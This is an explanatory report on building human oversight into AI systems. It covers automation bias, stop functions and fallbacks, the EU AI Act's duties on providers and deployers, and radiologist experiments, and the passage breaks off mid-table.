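# Building human oversight into AI systems: stop functions, fallbacks and whether duties on providers work

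## What it means to design a system for human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Some laws assign part of this work to the company that builds the system, which must make it possible for people to understand, monitor, override and stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, a tool that scores job applicants. Applicants record video answers to interview questions. One software module transcribes the answers, and another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, uses the transcripts to score each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 per cent. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite. The tool's known weakness is that a poor sound recording garbles the transcript, especially if the applicant's first language is not English, and this can lower the score for reasons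 unrelated to the job.

Two organisations share the task of catching this. The provider, the company that develops the tool and sells it under its own name, can build in a warning for bad audio or an unreliable transcript, a way to set a score aside, and a control that switches the scoring module off. It can also write instructions that explain what the score means and where it fails. The deployer, the employer that uses the tool, has to choose and train the hiring manager, leave enough time to watch the doubtful recordings, and accept the manager's decision when it goes against the score. A legal requirement on the provider to do its part is a design-level oversight duty, while the employer's part is operational oversight. The EU's AI Act splits the work in roughly this way for "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools, with Article 14 for providers and Article 26(2) for deployers.

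In such duties, understanding a system means knowing what it can and cannot do and reading its outputs correctly. Monitoring, as Gaube and colleagues define it, means observing the system's behaviour and outputs over time against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Overriding means disregarding, changing or reversing one output, as when the manager invites an applicant whom the tool scored at 35. A stop function interrupts the operation of the whole system. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) also counts calling in other people, such as developers, as a form of intervention, which matters because a hiring manager cannot repair a transcription module.

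Stopping a system helps only if it then causes no further harm, which is called being in a safe state. Switching off the scoring tool is safe enough, although applicants will have to wait, but switching off an aircraft in flight is not. A fallback must also take over after the stop, which may be a simpler system, a safe manoeuvre or a person. In the hiring case, the fallback is a group of managers who watch the interviews themselves. If the employer has cut that group because the tool does the work, the stop function still works technically but is not a practical option, because no one is left to take over the interviews.

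### In the loop and on the loop

The manager can oversee the same scoring tool in two ways. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted, so no rejection goes out until the manager has clicked on it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, the tool might automatically reject everyone below 40 per cent, and the manager might then have a day to reverse any rejection before the letter goes out.

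*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. It places the division between two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation, one where the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves and one where it gives the human a limited time to veto. If the person does nothing, the system waits in the first case and goes ahead in the second. People on the loop also differ in when they can act. A technician who studies weekly statistics on a tool that scores applicants can change how it treats next week's applicants, but can do nothing for those it has already rejected.

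Baum and Laux argue that a person on the loop who is well prepared and able to intervene may protect applicants better than a gate that requires a person to approve every decision. Someone who clicks "approve" each time without judging any of the decisions is in the loop but provides no oversight. Baum and Laux define oversight as inherently an on-the-loop role, so a hiring manager who both makes the decisions and checks the tool holds two roles with some tension between them. Not everyone uses the terms so strictly, but under either usage a mandatory click ensures that a person was present and gives little evidence of what they did.

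### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong output, as when the manager turns down a good applicant because a garbled transcript led to a score of 35. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the manager never opens a recording with a strong echo because the audio warning stayed off.

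Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, report that psychologists attribute automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, mainly to where people direct their attention. They also report that the bias is much older than current AI and has long been documented in aviation. Attention is limited, and a person who has watched a tool give sensible answers for months has good reason to direct it elsewhere. More reliable systems therefore tend to make overseers less vigilant. Experiments have found the effect among doctors reading medical images, for example.

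Some causes of automation bias depend on the provider of an AI system and others on the employer that deploys it. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability for outcomes, workload, task complexity, the social setting and the way the interface presents information. The provider controls the interface, the rest of the system's design and the content of the instructions. The employer controls most of the other factors, and the bias occurs in its workplace. Even if a provider meets all its legal duties, the employer may still assign one tired manager to review 400 applications.

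When people's bias toward accepting a system's recommendations is strong enough, their formal role in the decision stops mattering. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements in which people nominally decide but in practice adopt the system's recommendations. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were running on its own.

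### Bainbridge's ironies

Much of this was familiar forty years ago. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where control systems had taken over work that operators used to do by hand. She argued that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever nobody knew how to automate. The result is "an arbitrary collection of tasks", mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

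People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not solve the problem either, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because it was installed to make certain decisions faster and on more information than a person can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task", since the computer was brought in because human judgement fell short.

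Taking over from an automated system is also hard, because manual skill and knowledge of the process fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. An expert who has only watched for some years may have become inexperienced again. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing and where it is heading, which takes time to learn. Operators in manually run plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but an operator summoned by an alarm starts without this knowledge. The system usually hands over control when something has already gone wrong, so an operator who is out of practice needs more skill than usual.

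Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. She argued that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a growing fault hides it until the fault is out of control. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. She also expected the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, to require the greatest investment in operator training.

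These problems carry over only partly to a hiring tool. The half-hour limit applies to watching a display on which almost nothing happens, whereas a manager using a hiring tool opens one application after another. The loss of skill carries over better, since a manager who reads scores for three years gets little practice at judging interviews. The impossible task also carries over better, because if the employer bought the tool believing that it judges applicants better than managers do, it is hard to say on what basis a manager should overrule it.

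### Four conditions, and who can supply them

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person's oversight effectively reduces risk if and only if the person meets four conditions, each to a degree that suits the setting.

- **Causal power**: the person can actually change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does not work fails the test, and so does an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
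- **Epistemic access**: the person knows enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control**: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions**: the person wants to reduce the risks and gives proper weight to the interests of those affected.

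Each can fail while the others hold. The EDPS cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. Pilots were supposed to handle such situations, but because of limited transparency and inadequate training, they hesitated or struggled to override the software, and two aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. To illustrate a failure of intentions, Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. Some evidence suggests that this is a real problem. The EDPS summarises experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals, covering personnel decisions and lending. Participants did not tend to prefer the recommendations of a system built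 to reduce bias over those of one without that correction, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

A designer can supply the means for causal power and much of epistemic access. The technical features that Sterz and colleagues match to the four conditions all serve one or both of these. They are stop buttons and manual controls, adjustable speed and displays, explanations, readable inputs and outputs, and tools that pick out the cases worth reviewing. In their scheme, the other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, depend on the person and the workplace, through training, motivation, job design and freedom from conflicting roles.

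That division is a little too clean, because an interface can make oversight more or less bearable. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They reported doing better when they could concentrate on borderline cases or the system's known weaknesses, and a designer can make that easier. An employer, in turn, can take away what the designer supplied. An override button gives no causal power to a manager who expects trouble for pressing it, and an explanation that takes four minutes to read is useless to someone with thirty seconds per case. Simple, readable explanations can also mislead by making a wrong recommendation more convincing.

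### When review adds errors

Even a person who meets all four conditions makes mistakes, and some of them consist of changing outputs that were right. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article by oversight researchers for general readers, points out that people rely on AI too little as well as too much. Whether review helps therefore depends on three numbers. Let e be the system's error rate. Let d be the detection rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches and corrects. Let f be the false override rate, the share of the system's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review removes a share e × d of errors from the total and adds a share (1 − e) × f, so it reduces errors only if

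e × d > (1 − e) × f

Take 10,000 cases, a system that is wrong in 2% of them, and a reviewer who catches half of its errors.

| | f = 2% | f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| System errors before review | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that the reviewer corrects | 100 | 100 |
| Correct outputs that the reviewer spoils | 196 | 49 |
| Errors after review | 296 | 149 |

The reviewer in the middle column leaves 98 of every 100 correct outputs alone. But correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small rate of needless changes outweighs a large rate of catches. The break-even point is a false override rate of about 1%. If the provider improves the system until it errs in only 1% of cases, the break-even point falls to about 0.5%, so the reviewer has to override correct outputs even less often for the catches to outweigh the needless changes.

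The two rates also tend to move together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a faint signal from noise, to oversight. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more real errors but also raises more false alarms, and only better information or better judgement improves one rate without worsening the other. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a legal duty to counter automation bias may encourage providers to push people towards overcorrection, for example by displaying a warning that the system may be unreliable. Such a warning could raise both d and f, so the total could rise or fall.

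Selecting which cases to review is more promising. Suppose the scoring tool's audio warning picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and these contain 150 of the 200 errors. The reviewer from the middle column, who still corrects 50% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, looks only at those cases. The reviewer corrects 75 errors and spoils 17 correct outputs, so the total number of errors falls from 200 to 142. The 50 errors outside the selection get no review, so the result depends on how well the warning picks out errors.

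The formula treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are. Inviting an unsuitable applicant wastes an afternoon, while rejecting a suitable one because of an accent may be unlawful discrimination. A review that increases the number of errors could still be worthwhile if it replaces serious errors with minor ones. The formula also depends on people agreeing about what counts as an error. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a provider promises that its hiring tool will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. From ten women and ten men, the tool picks three women and four men. The ratio is 75%, which is unfair by the provider's own measure, but the employer may judge the selection of these seven people fair, and a court applying discrimination law would not be bound by either view.

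## The EU rule: Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems for human oversight. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its obligations concern these systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess, as with many medical devices. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and the administration of justice. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

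*Article 14* sets the rule on human oversight, and four other articles support it: *Article 9* on risk management, *Article 13* on instructions for use, *Article 15* on accuracy and robustness, and *Article 26* on the deployer. The European Commission publishes each of the five on its own web page. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the date from which all five apply but did not change their wording. As a result, providers of recruitment tools need not comply until December 2027, and there are no fines or court rulings under Article 14 from which to judge how well it works.

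### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires the provider to design and develop the system, with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A provider meets this duty if a suitable person could oversee the system effectively, whether or not anyone at the employer does so. The paragraph allows for either a human in the loop, such as a manager who approves each rejection, or a human on the loop, such as a technician who reads the system's weekly statistics.

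Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The overseer is therefore a last layer of protection and, like the operators Bainbridge described, has to deal with whatever the designer could not.

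Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible", identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the video interview tool, a warning about a doubtful transcript is a built-in measure. A rule that a second manager watches every tenth rejected interview is a measure for the employer, who has to provide that manager.

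Although a provider can choose between the two kinds of measure, it probably cannot leave a safeguard to the instructions when it could easily have built that safeguard into the system. Article 14(1) is about the design of the system, and Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as it can. The "technically feasible" condition does not include cost, though a provider could still argue that an expensive measure is out of proportion to the risk.

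Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do once the deployer has the system:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice and deal with malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- (b) remain aware that they may rely too readily on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of the interpretation tools and methods available;
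- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produced;
- (e) intervene in its operation or interrupt it, through a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Points (a) to (c) mostly concern what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and points (d) and (e) concern what they call causal power. The list leaves out their other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, which depend more on the employer.

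Article 14 requires all five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This makes sense for a rule that covers both hiring tools and systems that manage a gas supply, since an off switch may be enough for the hiring tool but dangerous for the gas supply. But the qualification also lets a provider argue that explaining each score in detail would be disproportionate, and Article 14 gives an authority no figure to check that argument against. It sets no minimum detection rate, no deadline for a stop to take effect and no limit on the number of cases per reviewer. The only number is in Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it.

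### The provider's supporting duties

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, estimates how serious they are, and updates the estimate with data from systems already in use. It then adopts measures that reduce the remaining risk to a level it judges acceptable. It must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. For the video interview tool, the provider should try to make the transcription work with poor recordings before it relies on a warning about them.

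When choosing these measures, the provider must consider the knowledge and training it can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which the deployer will probably use the system. A provider that knows hiring managers go through hundreds of applications in an afternoon therefore cannot design for a reviewer with unlimited time. But Article 9(3) limits this duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so the duty probably does not cover an employer's decision to halve its recruitment staff.

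Article 9 also comes close to requiring a test of oversight. The provider must test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, and the testing must ensure that the system meets all the requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 14. This suggests that the provider should measure whether people can oversee the system, for example by planting errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch. But the text does not mention such an experiment, and the provider chooses the thresholds. A provider that measured only the accuracy of its software could argue that it had tested the system, as the article requires, and that the reviewers are not part of the system.

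Under Article 13, the instructions for use that providers give deployers must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances known to affect that accuracy, the foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the oversight measures under Article 14, including technical aids for interpreting the output. According to *Recital 72* in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, transparency should help deployers fulfil their own obligations.

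Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when people interact with it. It allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". So the Act requires that a system can halt in a safe state, but not, in general, that anything take over afterwards. If the interruption itself would hurt people, a system may have no safe state without a fallback, and Article 14(4)(e) would then indirectly require one.

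### The deployer's duties

Article 26 requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure it uses the system according to the instructions. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

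The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on sale). It must report a serious incident immediately. It must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

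The words "authority" and "support" cover some of what a designer cannot provide. The Act does not define "support", but it could include enough time to review each application. If it does not, an employer could comply by giving one well-trained manager more applications than they can properly review.

The Omnibus weakened a related duty on AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires reviewers to have the necessary competence, so an employer cannot use the softer rule to justify assigning an unprepared one.

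### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, see a gap between these two sets of duties. They argue that providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take, but deployers do not have to implement those measures. In their reading, the general duty to follow the instructions does not clearly cover setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and the monitoring duty requires only passive observation and suspension when a risk arises. The deployer's only explicit oversight duty is then to appoint competent people.

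The wording of Article 26, however, suggests that deployers must implement the provider's oversight measures. Article 13(3)(d) requires the instructions to contain these measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the instructions. An employer that ignores a measure in the instructions is therefore not using the tool as instructed. Article 26(1) also refers to Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". A freedom to choose how to implement the measures makes little sense if the deployer need not implement them. A passage of the preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, likewise refers to people assigned to implement both the instructions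 and human oversight.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a stronger case that the duty can be weak in practice. If the instructions tell the employer to open the original application of everyone who scores within five points of the cut-off, an employer that never does this breaks Article 26(1). But if the instructions only recommend "appropriate human review", a glance at the ranking might be enough to comply. The provider writes the instructions and has a commercial reason to keep them undemanding, because buyers comparing tools will count the staff hours each one needs.

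Staffing is the hardest case. If the instructions limit each reviewer to 60 applications a day, the employer could argue that Article 26(3) lets it organise its own resources. The provider could argue that the limit is an oversight measure, because nobody can review properly without it. The Act does not settle this conflict. On a fair reading, deployers must implement the measures but have some discretion about how, and their duty is only as precise as the provider's instructions.

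### A recruitment tool, duty by duty

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs and cover letters, scores each applicant and explains the score in two sentences. The tool runs on a general-purpose language model from another company. An employer with 2,000 applicants uses it to choose 40 for interview. The main risk, that the tool will discriminate, is well known. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which CV screening with language models disadvantaged candidates by gender and race.

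The Act divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who holds the duty | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs from the model's supplier | Model supplier and tool provider | Article 25(4) |
| Look for bias against groups of applicants, reduce it through design and test the tool before sale | Tool provider | Article 9 |
| State the tool's accuracy, known weaknesses and, when appropriate, results for particular groups | Tool provider | Article 13 |
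| Help the manager to interpret a score, set it aside and stop the tool | Tool provider | Article 14 |
| Specify the review that the employer should organise, such as reading a sample of rejected applications | Tool provider | Articles 13 and 14 |
| Organise that review | Employer | Article 26(1) and (3) |
| Choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Employer | Article 26(2) |
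| Monitor the tool, suspend it if it may present a risk, and report the risk | Employer | Article 26(5) |
| Tell applicants that the employer is using the tool in decisions about them | Employer | Article 26(11) |

This division works less well for the written reasons, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the score came about. A manager who reads "limited leadership experience" may think this caused a low score when the real cause was a foreign university. Article 14(4)(c) requires the provider to enable the manager to interpret the output correctly, but the provider did not train the model and may know little about how it works internally. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's disclosure rules for model developers are not detailed enough to close this gap.

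The Omnibus partly addresses this problem. Article 25(4) now requires suppliers of AI models, among other companies, to conclude a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities and technical access the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, and a company that breaches this duty now risks a fine. But a supplier can share only the information it has. If nobody can tell why the model gave a certain score, the honest course is to leave out the written reasons, or to show the manager the passages of the CV and let the manager judge.

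An employer might also ask a general chatbot to rank the applicants instead of using the software company. Under Article 25, someone who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. The employer would then hold the duties in both halves of the table. The chatbot's developer would normally have to help with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, an employer with no engineers would owe the full design duty and could hardly fulfil it.

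Private employers often do not have to assess a high-risk system's impact on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Only some deployers have this duty, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that employment systems often do not trigger it. Employers may still need to carry out an assessment under data protection law, and Article 26(9) requires them to use the provider's instructions when they do.

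### Who answers for automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) names automation bias, the only cognitive bias mentioned in the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier rule in EU law that names a cognitive bias. The legislative history hardly explains the choice. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already contained the reference. The European Parliament had warned, citing experiments, that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and had called for safety by design and training, but the final preamble omits this explanation.

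Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that only the provider has an express duty to enable awareness of automation bias, even though the bias occurs at the employer, which also controls most of its causes. They trace this arrangement to European product safety law, which focuses on the maker of a product.

Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat the duty as one of notification only. Providers would add a paragraph to the manual warning reviewers that people tend to trust machines too much, and change nothing else. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14(1) requires that people can oversee the system effectively. If effectiveness is the legal test, a warning that has no effect fails it, and automation bias among reviewers can be evidence that the provider did not meet its duty.

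They interpret Article 26(2) as extending the duty to deployers. It does not mention automation bias, but it requires competence, training and support, and Article 14's expectations of overseers can be used to determine what these must include. On this view, an employer must also enable overseers to be aware of the bias, as far as the employer controls its causes. The argument is plausible, since it would be odd to count overseers as trained if they had never heard of a bias that the law is meant to make them aware of.

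Providers should be held responsible for the effectiveness of human oversight only within limits. Article 14 covers what people can do and what the system enables them to do, but no interface can keep a manager alert through 400 applications in a day, and it would be unfair to blame the provider for that manager's lapses. A better test would measure how reviewers perform under the conditions the provider should have expected, which Article 9 already requires it to consider. If ordinary managers with an ordinary workload miss most of the errors planted to test them, the design is at least partly at fault. If they catch most of the errors in the provider's tests but few at one employer, that employer should have to explain the difference.

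Proof is difficult in either case. A single decision almost never shows automation bias, because a careful reviewer can also agree with a wrong score. Psychologists demonstrate the bias in experiments with many decisions, and re-enacting an employer's review process for a court would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps of decisions. Logs showing that a manager confirmed 400 scores at four seconds each would be strong evidence. But an employer may delete its logs after six months, and a rejected applicant might not suspect anything by then.

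Making awareness the goal is also a problem, because a training video may raise a reviewer's awareness of the bias without reducing it, while halving the reviewer's workload may reduce the bias without raising awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the harmonised standards that will support the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and on all relevant biases. A standard could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They think testing each oversight arrangement experimentally might be the best approach, but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require anything so costly for every high-risk system.

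Automation bias can also undermine the distinction between high-risk systems and others. Under Article 6(3), Article 14 does not apply to an Annex III system if the provider's own assessment concludes that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment and is not meant to replace it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that such a system may still sway the person it supports. The exception excludes systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants should not qualify. For other tools, Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the provider address automation bias in its assessment before claiming the exception.

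Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an employer can comply fully with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make such a decision, if a hiring tool's score in effect determines who gets an interview and a manager only confirms the result.

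### The case for an open-ended rule

Despite these problems, a stricter law with fixed measures and numbers could do harm. For example, it might require a person to check every output. In the earlier calculation, doing so could increase the number of errors, while reviewing only the cases picked out by a good warning reduced it. Article 14 allows a provider to choose selective review, which such a requirement would forbid.

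The causes of automation bias also differ by setting, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that prescribing the same measures for all systems in advance would miss important context. Psychologists do not yet understand well how automation bias interacts with algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program even after it has proved more accurate than people. A warning designed for reviewers who trust a program too much could be wrong for those who already distrust it. General wording is also more likely to stay applicable as technology changes. The reference to automation bias dates from 2021, before employers had language models that could write reasons for a rejection, and it covers those tools without an amendment.

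Article 14 is worded in general terms, and the Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the members of the European committee that writes the standards come largely from industry, and that academics and civil society groups often lack the resources to take part. The standards have also come late, and the Omnibus gives this delay as one of its reasons for postponing the duties, which suggests that companies could not work with the general wording alone.

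As a middle course, the law could let providers choose any interface and pattern of review, but require them to report how many planted errors typical reviewers caught and how many correct outputs they wrongly changed. The testing rules in Article 9 provide a basis for this, but they do not specify which results a provider must measure, so whether buyers and authorities see such figures depends on the standards.

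South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is even less specific. Its Article 34 requires businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions, to provide for risk management, explanations, user protection and human supervision. The Act has no counterpart to the five abilities in Article 14(4) of the EU Act and does not expressly require a stop function that leads to a safe state. The duty falls on companies that develop AI and on companies that build it into products or services for others. It does not clearly cover an employer that only uses a purchased tool for its own recruitment, whereas Article 26 of the EU Act does. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, a tiny fraction of the EU maximum.

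### Dates, older systems and fines

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers. The earlier date applies to employment, among other fields, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The legislators cited both the late standards and delays in setting up the national authorities that are to enforce the rules.

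Many systems will escape the duties for longer. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules for high-risk systems apply to it only once its design changes significantly. After a single sale, the provider can keep selling copies of the same type and model under this exemption. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore reach new customers in 2030 without meeting Article 14. The exemption also covers deployers, so those customers would have no duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

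For tools that run on a language model, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Model suppliers regularly retire old versions, and a provider that switches to a new one may alter every score its tool produces. If that switch counts as a significant change, most such tools would come under Article 14 fairly soon. If only a redesign of the tool itself counts, the exemption could last for many years, even though the model that produces the scores is new.

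Providers that breach their obligations and deployers that breach Article 26 face the same maximum fine. *Chapter XII* of the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, sets this at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. For small mid-cap enterprises, companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business, the Omnibus makes the lower figure the maximum. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of up to €3 million. National authorities enforce the rules in most cases, but the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying model.

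The duty may still change for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14, and the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, including medical devices, the Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where existing safety law already gives equal or better protection. It can then limit how specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 apply, including the human oversight requirement, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall.

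## Doctors reading medical images with AI

Hospitals already use AI tools that mark suspicious areas on medical images or suggest how to classify them. These tools suit experiments on human oversight because researchers can show doctors images for which the right answer is already known. The experiments test an assumption behind Article 14, that a qualified person who is free to disregard an AI system's output will do so when it is wrong. They do not test compliance with Article 14, which is not due to apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

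### Wrong suggestions in a reading experiment

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists gave each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, which helps doctors decide on the next step. Beside each image they saw a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, with a heat map that they could switch off. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the researchers had simulated the AI system, but the radiologists believed they were seeing the output of a newly developed product.

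The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. The table combines the readers' results with their average experience with mammograms, which comes from *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, an article in the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging.

| Readers | Average experience with mammograms | Correct category after a correct suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
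|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell a reader with five months' experience from one with eleven years'. The difference in skill showed only when the suggestions were wrong, and even the most experienced readers then chose the right category less than half the time.

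All the readers could see the image and enter any category. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power and at least some epistemic access. Article 14(4)(d) requires little more than the freedom to disregard an output, which they had. The inexperienced readers may have had a sensible reason not to use that freedom, since they rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. People who expect to make more errors than the system have good reason to follow it, which is the same problem as Bainbridge's "impossible task".

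Experience protects readers better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans on which the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The groups were tiny, as was the group of five experts in the mammography experiment, so neither study gives a precise estimate of how much experience protects readers.

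### Did the readers remove more errors than they added?

The mammography experiment gives all three numbers in the earlier formula. The error rate e is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The detection rate d is in the table's last column, and the false override rate f is 100% minus the figure in the column before it.

This assumes that the figures for correct suggestions hold for the 28 in the main set of 40 mammograms, leaving aside the ten that built up trust. It also assumes that the reader's category is final, with no colleague to check it. For 1,000 mammograms with the same share of wrong suggestions, the results would be as follows.

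| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions before review | 300 | 300 | 300 |
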